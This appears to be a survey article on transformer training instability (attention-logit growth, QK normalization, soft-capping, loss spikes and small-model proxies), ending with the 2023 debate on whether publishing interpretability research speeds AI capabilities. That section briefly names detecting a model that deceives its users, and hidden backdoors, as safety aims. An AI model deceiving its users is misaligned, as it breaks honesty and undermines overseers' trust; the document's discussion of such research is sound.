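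Growth in a query or key vector can also encourage growth in the other. *QUEST* (2026) describes how training can lengthen a token's key if attending to that token helps reduce the loss. The longer key attracts more attention from queries generally, and the related queries may then grow too. Training settings also affect logit growth. Wortsman and colleagues produced it in small models just by raising the learning rate, and *MERIT* (2025) reports that training with very large batches raises the maximum logit.

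*Dense Local Dependencies Induce Attention-Logit Explosion* (Hajra, 2026), a revision of a 2025 paper, proposes a more recent explanation based on the structure of language. The logits for a text of n tokens form an n × n table, but if each query and key has d entries, the table's rank, meaning the number of independent patterns among its rows, is at most d. If every token needs its own mixture of many nearby tokens, the rank of the ideal attention table grows with the length of the text. The softmax can partly make up for the gap between this rank and d, but Hajra argues that doing so requires larger and larger logits.

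Hajra first tested this on an artificial task in which each token had to attend to a random half of the 50 tokens before it. With 25 entries per query and key, the largest logit needed for a given accuracy rose rapidly as the sequence grew from 100 to 2,500 tokens. A head that could see only the preceding 50 tokens needed much smaller logits, which were nearly the same at 500 and 2,500 tokens. An ordinary head, without that limit, also needed much smaller logits when each query and key had 50 entries instead of 25.

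The same pattern appeared in a small GPT-2 model trained on books. With 64 entries per query and key, training was stable on sequences of 512 tokens but diverged on sequences of about 2,000 and 8,000. Raising the number of entries to 256 made the 2,000-token run stable. Replacing just one of the 12 heads in each layer with a local head kept training stable for at least 20,000 steps on sequences of about 32,000 tokens. To check that the density of local connections mattered, Hajra blocked a random share of each token's connections to its nearest 100 or so neighbours. Training remained unstable with 10% or 50% of them blocked, but was stable with 90% blocked.

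These runs diverged in bfloat16, but 32-bit runs at both of the longer lengths stayed stable even though their logits also grew. Large logits therefore do not always cause divergence. Rounding is part of the problem, because neighbouring bfloat16 numbers close to 1,000 are 4 apart, and the softmax turns a difference of 4 between two logits into a factor of about 55 between their attention weights.

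Hajra's explanation probably covers only some cases. ViT-22B has 256 tokens per image and 128 entries in each query and key vector, a ratio of 2, while the GPT-2 model was still stable at a ratio of 8. A high learning rate is a more likely cause of the logit growth Google saw. Hajra also found that models were more stable with rotary position encoding, which favours nearby tokens. Most current language models use this encoding, so the effect may be weaker in them than in the GPT-2 experiments.

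If large logits compensate for a limit on what heads can represent, normalizing them away should make the model perform worse. In Hajra's tests, QK normalization stabilized long-sequence training, but the loss after 25,000 steps was about 3.16, compared with 2.77 for a model with local heads.

### Soft-capping and the spread of QK normalization

The main rival to QK normalization is soft-capping, which compresses the logits after the dot product. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) traces it to a 2016 paper by Bello and colleagues. The usual formula is

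z′ = c · tanh(z/c)

Soft-capping with c = 50 turns a logit of 5 into 4.98, one of 50 into 38.1, and one of 500 into almost exactly 50. Ordinary logits hardly change, and no logit can exceed the cap. But soft-capping does not stop the queries and keys from growing. Once two logits have reached 500 and 600, both come out as almost exactly 50, so the attention weights no longer reflect the difference between them, and almost no gradient gets through to correct them. QK normalization avoids this by removing the lengths of q and k from the calculation. *Controlling changes to attention logits* instead sets learning rates for individual parameters so that the logits do not change too much in one step.

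Google's open model Gemma 2 used soft-capping in 2024, but Gemma 3 replaced it with QK normalization in 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, also from 2025, normalize queries and keys too. OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes the queries of all the heads in a layer together, and likewise the keys. This limits their combined size but not each head's share of it. In a layer with 32 heads of 128 entries each, a single head could in principle account for all of the combined size and reach logits of 362. Normalizing each head separately would limit them to 11.3.

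This gap caused problems with Muon, a newer optimizer that computes its update from a whole weight matrix at once. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that used OLMo-3's normalization and was trained with Muon. Its attention logits kept growing, and the query and key weights of some heads became much larger than those of others. Normalizing each head separately stopped the growth. Wortsman and colleagues had found in 2023 that separate normalization gave slightly better results. The NCP team still used the OLMo-3 version in its main experiments to keep the comparison with the original model fair.

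Some models compress their keys to save memory, which makes the keys hard to normalize because the calculation seems to need the full key. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) offers a solution. In runs with a 400-million-parameter model, its maximum logit stayed lower than with QK-Clip, which shrinks the query and key weights when a logit passes a threshold. The maximum still rose slowly before levelling off, because the normalization has learned gains that can grow even when the normalized vectors cannot.

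In other models the gains may not level off. NVIDIA added QK normalization to Kumo Tabular, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, after the learned factors that multiply the attention logits grew too large in longer runs and bigger models. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports that, without the normalization, this growth led to abrupt jumps in the loss and gradient norm. With it, the gains in one layer kept growing while the loss stayed almost constant and the gradient norm rose only later, so monitoring the loss alone would not have revealed the problem. The developers applied weight decay to the gains to limit their growth.

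## Loss spikes and small-scale proxies, 2022 to 2025

The teams that trained the first language models with more than 100 billion parameters struggled mostly with loss spikes. A spike can come and go within a dozen steps, whereas attention logits usually take thousands of steps to grow out of control. Smaller versions of the same models often trained smoothly, so the spikes were hard to study at small scale. Researchers developed theories about the optimizer and built small-scale proxies, which are small models set up to show an instability that otherwise appears only in large ones.

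### How the first very large runs coped

Google's PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, had loss spikes during training in 2022. *COPUS* (2026) puts the number at roughly 20, while *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) reports dozens. After a spike, the PaLM team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipped 200 to 500 batches of text, and the spike did not return. The team later fed the skipped batches to the model, and they caused no spike. The text alone was therefore not the cause, and a spike seemed to require a particular batch at a particular point in training.

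Skipping batches required no understanding of the fault, but another PaLM remedy did follow from a measurement. The team had noticed that the output logits, the scores that the final matrix gives to every token in the vocabulary, could drift to extreme values. The ordinary loss does nothing to stop this, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The team therefore added a penalty called z-loss. If the output logits are y₁, y₂ and so on, and Z = Σ exp(yⱼ), then

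total loss = prediction loss + 0.0001 · (ln Z)²

If ln Z starts at zero and every logit falls by 100, the predictions stay the same, but the penalty rises from 0 to 1 nat, which is large enough to push the logits back up.

Meta's OPT, with 175 billion parameters, had similar trouble in the same year. When the loss diverged, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Their paper, *OPT*, also reports at least 35 manual restarts in two months because of hardware failures. Meta published the run's daily logbook with the model (Meta AI, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*). The logbook is 114 pages long, according to a forum post, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*.

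When training diverged, Zhang, Roller and colleagues used two internal statistics to choose a checkpoint to restart from. The first was the loss scale. FP16 training multiplies the loss by this factor so that small gradients don't round to zero, and the software lowers it whenever the gradients overflow. The second was the length of the final layer's activation vectors. Divergence tended to coincide with a crash in the scale factor and a spike in the activations, so they restarted from points where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations would shrink. The statistics did not identify the cause of the divergence. The team also tried switching from Adam to plain gradient descent, which soon stopped making progress, and resetting the scale factor, which helped only sometimes.

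*GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022), from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, came closest to diagnosing the spikes. It describes a 130-billion-parameter model trained on 768 GPUs for about two months, after more than 30 preliminary trials at that scale had failed. The team saw attention scores grow beyond the range of FP16, a few months before Dehghani and colleagues reported the same kind of growth in a vision model. They also noticed that training usually collapsed a few steps after the gradient norm jumped. By comparing layers, they traced most of these jumps to the embedding layer, the table in which the model looks up each token's first vector. Early in training, its gradient norm was often several orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers.

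Their remedy was to shrink that gradient. They replaced each embedding vector e with

αe + (1 − α) · constant copy of e

The two parts add up to e, so the model's predictions don't change. But no gradient flows through the constant copy, so the embedding layer receives only a fraction α of the gradient. Setting α to 0.1 removed most of the spikes. The final run had only three divergences, all late in training, and shrinking the gradient further helped with those too.

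It is not obvious why shrinking the embedding gradient works. Adam divides each gradient by its own recent size, so a constant factor of 0.1 should nearly cancel out. Gradient clipping may explain it. When the embedding gradient jumps, clipping scales down every other layer's gradient as well, and a smaller embedding gradient would prevent that. Zeng and colleagues found the faulty layer by measuring it, but they chose the fix by trying several options, and it had already appeared in the image-generation model CogView.

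Skipping batches remains a routine precaution. The training system in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter model, skips the update when it detects a spike and puts the data back into a later batch at random. The report describes spikes as difficult to eliminate completely.

### Why Adam might cause spikes

One of the oldest explanations is that Adam's memory is out of date. After each new gradient g, Adam updates s, the running average whose square root divides the weight's step:

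s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)g²

The average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β₂) steps, which is about 1,000 for β₂ = 0.999 and 20 for β₂ = 0.95. If a weight's gradients stay small for a long time and then suddenly grow, s is still small and the step is too large. Suppose a gradient has been 0.001 for a long time and jumps to 0.1. With β₂ = 0.999 and the usual β₁ = 0.9 for the average of the gradients themselves, the next step is 3.3 times the learning rate. With β₂ = 0.95, s catches up almost immediately and the step is 0.49 times the learning rate.

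*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) gives direct evidence for this explanation. In a transformer with about 10 million parameters, the loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, s for the embedding and value matrices was multiplied by 0.999003 at each step. This is almost exactly β₂, so the new gradients added almost nothing to the average. Lowering β₂ reduced the number of spikes in this model and in a 187-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens.

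A growing learning rate can have the same effect as growing gradients. In *COPUS*, the batch size increases several times during training, and the learning rate rises with it. Because the average s still reflects the old batch size, the updates are too large until s adjusts. The resulting spikes last only a few steps.

Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, offer a broader theory, based on the curvature of the loss. For a single weight x with loss ½λx², the curvature is λ and each step of plain gradient descent gives

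x ← x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

If λ is greater than 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1, so each step moves x to the other side of the minimum and further away from it. Momentum, which averages recent gradients, cancels part of this back-and-forth movement and raises the threshold by a factor of (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁). For β₁ = 0.9 this factor is 19, so the threshold becomes 38/η. Zhai and colleagues used this threshold in their study of entropy collapse.

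In Adam, the relevant curvature is the preconditioned sharpness, the largest curvature after rescaling each weight's direction to account for its √s. Because s keeps changing, the threshold may not apply, so Cohen and colleagues first tested a "frozen" version of Adam, with s fixed at values from the middle of an earlier run. When they trained a small image classifier with it, the preconditioned sharpness rose to 38/η and levelled off. With ordinary Adam, it did the same at every learning rate they tried. They computed each gradient in these tests from the whole training set, but they saw similar behaviour with ordinary batches, especially large ones, and in translation transformers.

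Training therefore tends to bring the model to the edge of instability and keep it there. When the sharpness exceeds the threshold, stability can return either because the weights move to a region with lower curvature or because s grows and makes the steps smaller. Wortsman and colleagues explain that a large β₂ keeps s from adjusting quickly, so the weights have to move, and the loss spikes while they do. A small β₂ lets s adjust in time to prevent the spike. This theory includes the older idea of an outdated average as a special case.

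*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives a toy example of a loss spike that ends without intervention. Gradient descent adjusts two weights so that their product matches a target number, starting in a steep region with a learning rate of 0.95. The loss rises tenfold within two steps. The weights then settle where the curvature is 2.01, just below the stability limit of 2/0.95, or about 2.11.

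### Molybog and colleagues on vanishing gradients

Lowering β₂ does not remove every spike. Molybog and colleagues at Meta used β₂ = 0.95 to train models with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters. The largest had prominent spikes, the 65-billion-parameter model had moderate ones, and the two smallest had none. The team proposed a different mechanism, in which the main factor is ε, the small constant in Adam's update, m / (√s + ε).

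The process begins when the gradients of some layers, usually early ones, fall far below ε, which was 10⁻⁸ in these runs. If m and √s are both 10⁻¹⁰, the update is only about 1% of its normal size, so the layer almost stops changing. Because the largest model also averaged each gradient over 65,536 samples, little random variation remained, and such a layer received nearly the same gradient at each step. Its values of m/√s then gathered around two peaks, one positive and one negative, instead of the single bell curve seen in healthy layers. This has no visible effect as long as ε dominates the update's denominator.

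Meanwhile the later layers keep learning. Eventually a batch requires a change in the early layers, and their gradients rise above ε. With m and √s at 10⁻⁷, the update is about 91% of its normal size. Almost every weight in these layers takes a nearly full step at the same time, in a direction poorly suited to reducing the loss. The next gradient is larger still and sets off a chain reaction. Once the gradients vary widely again, the two peaks merge into one and the loss can recover.

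This account explains why skipping a batch worked for PaLM and why the same batch did no harm later. Measurements from the 546-billion-parameter run also support it. Four layers had gradient norms well below ε, and around two spikes, the early layers' gradients rose one step before the loss did. Molybog and colleagues did not find the two-peaked pattern in the smaller models that trained without spikes. But they only observed these runs. They blamed Adam because every large run had used some version of it, and acknowledged that a comparison with another optimizer was still needed.

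The theory also led to a possible warning system. Engineers could monitor m/√s with the dip statistic, a statistical test for two peaks, and lower ε or reset the optimizer when the distribution changed shape. In the first experiments, this kept the two-peaked pattern from forming.

Ai2's *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* suggests that a 7-billion-parameter model may have become unstable because its embedding vectors shrank and outlier features appeared in its early layers. That would support the guess by Dettmers and colleagues that outliers can make training unstable, although the analysis does not prove cause and effect.

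Researchers have not agreed on what causes loss spikes. *Initialization of Large Language Models via Reparameterization to Mitigate Loss Spikes* (2024) describes the causes as "still under intense discussion". In November 2026, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* still listed as an open problem whether the spikes in large runs are crossings of the stability threshold or something else. The evidence for an outdated second-moment estimate s is the most direct, because changing β₂ changes the number of spikes, but this evidence comes from models thousands of times smaller than PaLM.

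### Reproducing instability in small models

Molybog and colleagues studied large models because they doubted that a spike in a small model would have the same causes or respond to the same fixes. Later in 2023, Wortsman and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that small models can reproduce at least some of the failures of large ones. Justin Gilmer, who had worked on the edge-of-stability paper, proposed plotting final loss against learning rate for models of different sizes. He also ran the first experiments that reproduced attention logit growth in small models.

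The team trained GPT-2-style models on web text for 100,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens. Each model size went through seven peak learning rates: 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. To summarize the results, they defined learning-rate sensitivity as

average over η of [ min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ* ]

Here ℓ(η) is the final validation loss at learning rate η, ℓ₀ is the loss before training, and ℓ* is the lowest loss at any of the seven rates. Using the smaller of ℓ(η) and ℓ₀ means a diverged run counts as no worse than an untrained model. An untrained model that gives each of the 32,101 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability has a loss of about 10.4.

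The following numbers are invented to show how the measure works:

| Peak learning rate | Final loss, model A | Final loss, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.001 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.003 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.03 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | diverged | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | diverged | 3.5 |
| **Sensitivity** | **2.23** | **0.16** |

Both models have the same best loss, but a badly chosen learning rate is much more likely to ruin model A. The sensitivity measure can also mislead, because a model that learns nothing at any learning rate has a sensitivity of zero. Wortsman and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the full curve as well.

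Without QK normalization, the highest learning rate at which a model could train fell as models grew. With it, even a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3, which is 1,500 times the peak rate of 0.0002 that Meta had used for its 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model. Larger models were still more sensitive to the learning rate than smaller ones, even with QK normalization.

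The output logit drift seen in PaLM also appeared in small models. In a model with 2.4 million parameters, trained at a learning rate of 0.1, the output logits became very negative towards the end of training. Without weight decay, this happened at every model size, and z-loss prevented it. In the larger models, weight decay was enough to prevent the drift.

With both remedies in place, the team tested other common techniques. A longer warm-up lowered sensitivity, especially in larger models. Keeping weight decay independent of the learning rate, rather than multiplying the two as popular software libraries do, also lowered it. Adding layers raised sensitivity faster than widening them did. The team also tried μParam, which lowers the learning rate of wide layers so that the best rate for a small model remains the best for a large one. μParam kept the best rate steady, but it did not lower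 the loss or remove the need for QK normalization at high learning rates.

### Predicting a failure before it happens

To predict whether a larger model would diverge, Wortsman and colleagues plotted the maximum attention logit in the first layer against model size for each learning rate and fitted a quadratic curve. Every run whose maximum exceeded 10,000 had diverged. At a learning rate of 0.01, no model so far had exceeded that threshold, but the curve predicted that one with 4.8 billion parameters would. They trained it without QK normalization, and it diverged, with a maximum logit close to the predicted value. This was a single successful forecast, at a learning rate far above normal for a model of that size, but it shows that an internal statistic can help predict a failure that the loss of smaller models does not reveal.

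The forecast depended on a threshold that the team had found by watching other models fail. To test whether one small model could have revealed it, they rescaled the queries and keys in a 10-million-parameter network to bring the maximum attention logit to about a chosen value. Performance got worse at around 1,000. At 10,000, the loss was higher than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers, which can only guess the next token from the current one. Large logits therefore do serious damage even in a tiny model. But this test imposed them suddenly, whereas in a real run they grow gradually and the rest of the network has time to adapt.

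Wortsman and colleagues then looked for undocumented problems and found that typical gradients shrank as either the model or the learning rate grew. In their largest runs, these gradients were close to Adam's default ε of 10⁻⁸. This resembles the first stage of the process Molybog and colleagues had described. Wortsman's team traced the small gradients to growth of the residual stream before the final normalization. In a 4.8-billion-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.3, lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss and kept the gradients from collapsing. Raising it to 10⁻⁶ made training diverge.

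This was the closest the study came to a new diagnosis. Engineers had already found and fixed the other two instabilities in very large models, and experiments on small models confirmed that the fixes worked. The main gain was lower cost, because engineers no longer needed a failed full-scale run to test a stability fix.

### How far the proxies transfer

Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence but not fast spikes, apart from discussing the edge-of-stability theory. It was therefore uncertain whether researchers could use small models to study the spikes in PaLM and OPT. Later research suggests that they can, but that a small model can easily fail to reproduce a problem if it differs from the large model in a relevant way.

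A learning rate that works for small models can destabilize wider ones. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) compares six-layer models that differ only in width, all trained at a learning rate of 2/1,024, or about 0.002. Models up to a width of 1,024 showed no sign of instability. At a width of 3,072, the loss spiked between steps 1,000 and 10,000 before recovering. Setting each learning rate to 2 divided by the model's width gave nearly the same results at small widths and removed the instability in the wide models. Small models at a normal learning rate would not have shown that this adjustment was necessary.

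*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* reports that loss spikes did not occur in models with fewer than 10 layers and seemed to become more likely as layers were added. A proxy with fewer than 10 layers would therefore have missed them. Switching to pre-norm placement and lowering β₂ prevented the spikes in the large model, which fits the theory that spikes occur when the optimizer's second-moment estimate is outdated.

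A short proxy run can miss failures that come late. In K2-V2, the vast majority of spikes fell within the first 40% of training. *K2-Horizon* used the same detector on a similar model with 32 billion parameters and found only 52% of spikes in that period. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* describes "time bombs", runs that look healthy for most of training and then get steadily worse without recovering. Two 404-million-parameter models had almost the same loss through most of a 96-billion-token run, until the one with the higher learning rate failed.

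The time bombs also helped to explain z-loss, four years after PaLM. The gradients for the final matrix add up to zero across the vocabulary because the predicted probabilities and the one-hot target each sum to 1, so plain gradient descent leaves the average output logit unchanged. Adam's step sizes differ between common and rare tokens, so the updates no longer cancel and the average drifts. The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but bfloat16 rounds larger numbers more coarsely, so the differences between logits become less and less accurate.

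*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* compares three levels of precision for the final layer in models with 28 million parameters. Runs that stored and computed everything in that layer in bfloat16 failed first. Runs that kept a 32-bit copy of the weights but computed in bfloat16 failed later, and fully 32-bit runs stayed stable with all five random seeds. Z-loss prevented the failures and kept rounding errors small, as did using gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam in the final layer alone.

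The same experiments show how much a proxy's behavior depends on its design. The small models had fast spikes when they used RMSNorm without learned gains. Adding the gains greatly reduced those spikes in five pairs of otherwise identical runs, but did not stop the time bombs. According to the paper, these findings may not fully apply to spikes that arise naturally in larger models, because the experiments relied on unusually high learning rates.

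Newer optimizers complicate the comparison because a learning rate of 0.01 produces updates of different sizes in Muon and Adam. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) rescales Muon's updates to match the typical size of AdamW's, so that one tuned learning rate works for both. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) measures sensitivity at multiples of each optimizer's own best rate, from 1 to 8. Above the best rate, the loss rose more with Muon than with AdamW. At up to four times the best rate, the largest values in the residual stream were also two to three times as large with Muon as with AdamW. Fast spikes were much harder to produce, and the stress test yielded seven, six of them at 16 times the best rate.

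*How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that the best learning rate for mixture-of-experts models under μParam tends to increase with model size, while the highest stable rate stays the same. A rate tuned on a small model is therefore too low for a large one, and the large model's best rate is uncomfortably close to the highest stable rate. The paper proposes a new scaling rule that keeps both rates roughly constant as the model gets wider.

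Even large trial runs can fail to reveal instability. In 2025, Marin, a project that trains language models in public, left QK normalization out of a 32-billion-parameter run after smooth trials with 22 and 70 billion parameters. The loss then spiked repeatedly. Unusually large weight updates came just before every spike, but clipping the updates, tightening gradient clipping and skipping abnormal steps made little difference. The loss recovered from the early spikes, but after a later one it settled at a higher level. Neither skipping the bad step nor switching to the Muon optimizer solved the problem.

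The Marin team finally added QK normalization partway through the run, keeping the existing weights and the optimizer's running averages and warming up the learning rate again. The modified model caught up after about 6.5 billion tokens, ended up slightly better than before, and stopped spiking. Wortsman and colleagues had tested QK normalization only against slow divergence, but in this run it also stopped fast spikes. Marin's account does not report measuring the attention logits first, and the team chose QK normalization because it had worked for other teams.

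## The dispute since 2023 over whether interpretability research speeds up AI progress

In 2023, while researchers at Google and Apple were publishing their work on attention logits and entropy collapse, people in AI safety were arguing about whether to publish research on model internals. The argument was mainly about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs, for example by finding out what each attention head does. Researchers might one day use it to detect that a model is deceiving its users, but engineers might also use it to build a more powerful model.

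In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) set out the arguments and collected opinions from several safety researchers. They concluded that there was no general answer and advised researchers to weigh how much each result would help safety against how much it would help capabilities. They recommended sharing work that could greatly advance capabilities with a few trusted people and organizations first, and widely publishing work that was unlikely to do so.

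### The argument for caution

The worry is that understanding a system makes it easier to improve. Hobbhahn and Chan compared this to biology, where a better understanding of the body led to better medicine. They admitted that the history of AI gave the worry less support, because most gains had come from a mix of high-level insights and trial and error, and very few from research that interpreted particular networks. But they suspected that the tools were not good enough yet. If a tool's value for capabilities rises with its value for safety, the small effect so far is weak evidence about what better tools will do.

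Lucius Bushnaq, one of the researchers whose opinions they collected, thought that safety would probably require researchers to know enough to write a language model roughly as good as GPT-2 by hand in C. Engineers had found current architectures mostly by guesswork, so anyone with that much insight could probably build far better ones. A commenter on the post made the same point by placing safety and capabilities on a single "tech tree", a term from strategy games in which each invention opens the way to others. The commenter compared this to quantum mechanics, which does not divide neatly into a branch for reactors and a branch for bombs.

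An insight that helps both safety and capabilities may help one more than the other. Some participants expected capabilities to benefit more, because improving a model is easier than making it safe and far more people work on capabilities. Another participant objected that if engineers already have many ways to improve a model, one more may hardly matter, whereas the first workable approach to a safety problem could matter a great deal. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether capabilities researchers are short of ideas.

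Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and others argued that interpretability research might start to speed up AI progress as models grow more expensive. Trial and error would cost more, so engineers may turn to research on model internals for ideas instead. Something close to this happened with training failures, since no company could afford to repeat a run like PaLM's dozens of times to see which change stopped the loss spikes. However, Wortsman and colleagues showed later in 2023 that engineers can do much of the trial and error on small models, so the cost of large ones does not force them to understand what went wrong.

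Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-time supporter of interpretability, wanted the field to grow but keep its findings private. In Hobbhahn and Chan's post, he described an ideal community whose members would share research freely with each other, withhold it from everyone else and promise not to use it to advance capabilities. He guessed in 2023 that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve AI, and he accepted that secrecy would slow the field's growth. But he expected a successful field to stumble on serious capability gains before it made AI safe, and thought researchers would have to stop sharing their work publicly before then. He considered it much more urgent to stop publishing research that was openly about capabilities.

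### The argument for openness

In another forum discussion that year, a commenter challenged those who thought interpretability research sped up AI progress to name one substantial advance in the state of the art that it had decisively influenced. The commenter believed that the research had produced almost no spillover, and proposed measuring whether each technique improved a safety score, such as the detection of hidden backdoors in a model, and whether it also raised scores for general ability.

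This test suits a technique that researchers can switch on and off, but it is much less useful for knowledge, which may shape someone else's design years later. Clark and colleagues measured attention to BERT's separator tokens in 2019. Their work did not improve BERT, so the test would have found no spillover. Two years later, Bondarenko and colleagues used their findings to explain the outliers that had ruined an 8-bit version of the model.

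Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, did not think researchers should try to predict such indirect effects. In the 2023 post, Nanda argued that foreseeing everything others might build on a basic finding was too hard, and that trying to would probably paralyse the field. Nanda suggested asking instead whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. Nanda thought beginners in particular worried far too much, since a first project was unlikely to produce good research, let alone an accidental breakthrough. Nanda cared more about what the field rewarded, and did not want the most prestige to go to work that made models better.

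Stephen Casper, another contributor, doubted that mechanistic interpretability deserved special suspicion, since the same question arises for any basic research into how neural networks learn. Many methods that make a network easier to interpret also make it worse at its task, and Casper thought it was especially important to publish those. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, had also begun as safety research and was already changing the world. Casper noted that people were only now asking whether it had done more good than harm.

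Supporters of openness also argued that secrecy would slow the development of interpretability tools, because software improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix small faults. One commenter was willing to see AI capabilities arrive six months earlier if, five years on, everyone who trained a model could easily look inside it and did so. That trade is reasonable only if looking inside makes models much safer, which nobody could yet demonstrate.

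Participants in the dispute hardly mentioned failed training runs. James Payor came closest in a comment on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, arguing that understanding gives people some slack, which they soon use up by building something larger and more complicated. Payor's examples of how this could happen were a key detail about how gradients flow through a deep network and a way to quantize a network so that it runs faster. Payor wasn't satisfied with these examples and cited no actual case. But in 2022, Zeng and colleagues had already traced loss spikes to the gradients of the embedding layer, and Dettmers and colleagues had already used outlier dimensions to make 8-bit models work.

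### H3, the test case of the time

The debate had one real example, H3 (short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos"), a language model design published by a team of academics in December 2022. H3 replaces most or all attention with a state space model, which passes information along the sequence in a running summary instead of comparing every pair of tokens. According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 forum post about H3, the computation needed for a text of n tokens grows with n² for attention and with n log n for H3. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens therefore takes 100 times as much computation with attention, but only about 13 times as much with H3.

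The idea came partly from interpretability. Researchers at Anthropic had described induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever followed it. If "Dr Okafor" appears earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely after the next "Dr". H3's designers turned this behaviour into a small test, found that existing state space models did badly on it, and built a layer that could recall earlier tokens and compare them. Hyena, which built on H3, also drew on this research. Its acknowledgements, quoted in the case study, say the work "would not have been possible without" several sources of help, including research on the mechanisms of transformers.

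Acknowledgements are often generous, so they are weak evidence of what would have happened without the work they credit. H3 is a stronger case because the interpretability finding supplied the test that guided its design. But *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concluded that H3 and Hyena would probably not bring powerful AI much closer, since this type of architecture seemed unlikely to become the state of the art. The example mattered more as a sign that understanding models better could lead to more capable ones, as the general argument held.

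Chan, however, thought that H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction, though it was one reason for writing the post with Hobbhahn. Other teams had credited interpretability for improvements, but as far as Chan knew, none of those improvements had reached the best models or kept working as models grew. Chan attributed this to the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods that make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods with human knowledge built in.

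The poor survival rate only partly reassured Chan, because when so few advances last, each failure gives little information about the next, and a single success could have a very large effect. Hobbhahn and Chan had similarly argued that a researcher who publishes five minor results without causing harm learns little about whether publishing a major one would be harmless.

Later events have weakened the claim that nothing lasts. Mamba, a state space model that Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in late 2023, took part of its basic block from H3, and NVIDIA has since used Mamba layers in large language models. It is hard to tell how much of Mamba's success is due to induction heads, since that success also depended on new mathematics and fast code for graphics cards.

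The discussion of H3 also produced a list of exceptions to the bitter lesson, meaning changes to neural networks that remained useful at scale. The list included attention, residual connections (the additions that form the residual stream), better ways of encoding position, and layer normalization. Residual connections and normalization help largely by making deep networks easier to train. If the changes that survive scaling are often the ones that keep training stable, then a new architecture like H3 was perhaps the wrong place to look for spillover.

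In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford uses one item on this list to argue against the bitter lesson. He recounts how researchers studied the weaknesses of absolute positional encodings, which give each position in a text its own label, and replaced them with schemes that let models handle very long texts. Making the models larger would not have solved the problem. The example shows that analysis can lead to a simple change that scales well. It is less clear whether the analysis counts as interpretability, and Potts says it does only "in a broad sense".

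### What counts as interpretability

Unlike H3, QK normalization was clearly part of leading open models by 2025, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Whether it answers the 2023 challenge depends on how it was found and on what counts as interpretability.

Under the narrow definition, an interpretability result must explain how something works inside the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms that underlie a network's capabilities. Other researchers in this tradition study how a network represents a concept, such as a place or a lie.

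In the discussion of H3, one participant suggested a much broader definition of interpretability, which includes any way of predicting or describing a model's behaviour that uses more than its inputs and outputs. The participant considered this kind of research clearly important, but thought the case for mechanistic interpretability's usefulness was not yet very strong.

The maximum attention logit easily meets the broad definition of interpretability. Nobody can compute it from a model's prompts and answers alone, and Wortsman and colleagues used it to predict that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would diverge. Potts explicitly includes this kind of research, and writes that long, field-wide study of attention, including outlier values and attention sinks, has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". Much of that study was informal and relied on intuition and trial and error, but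 Potts maintains that "it is still interpretability work". Potts thinks a definition that includes the analysis but excludes any improvement that follows from it is too narrow.

Under the broad definition, most neural network engineering could count as interpretability, because a gradient norm also comes from inside the model and training itself works by computing activations and gradients. The claim that interpretability speeds up AI progress would then be true almost by definition, and would not help a researcher decide whether to publish a paper on how models represent lies.

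The narrow definition of interpretability excludes a logged maximum on its own. If an attention head's largest logit is 50,000, an engineer knows that its softmax is probably saturated, but not which tokens the head compares or what it contributes to the prediction. A head that tracks grammar and one that does nothing useful could both produce that number. The engineer can also respond by normalizing every head in the model, without finding out what any of them does.

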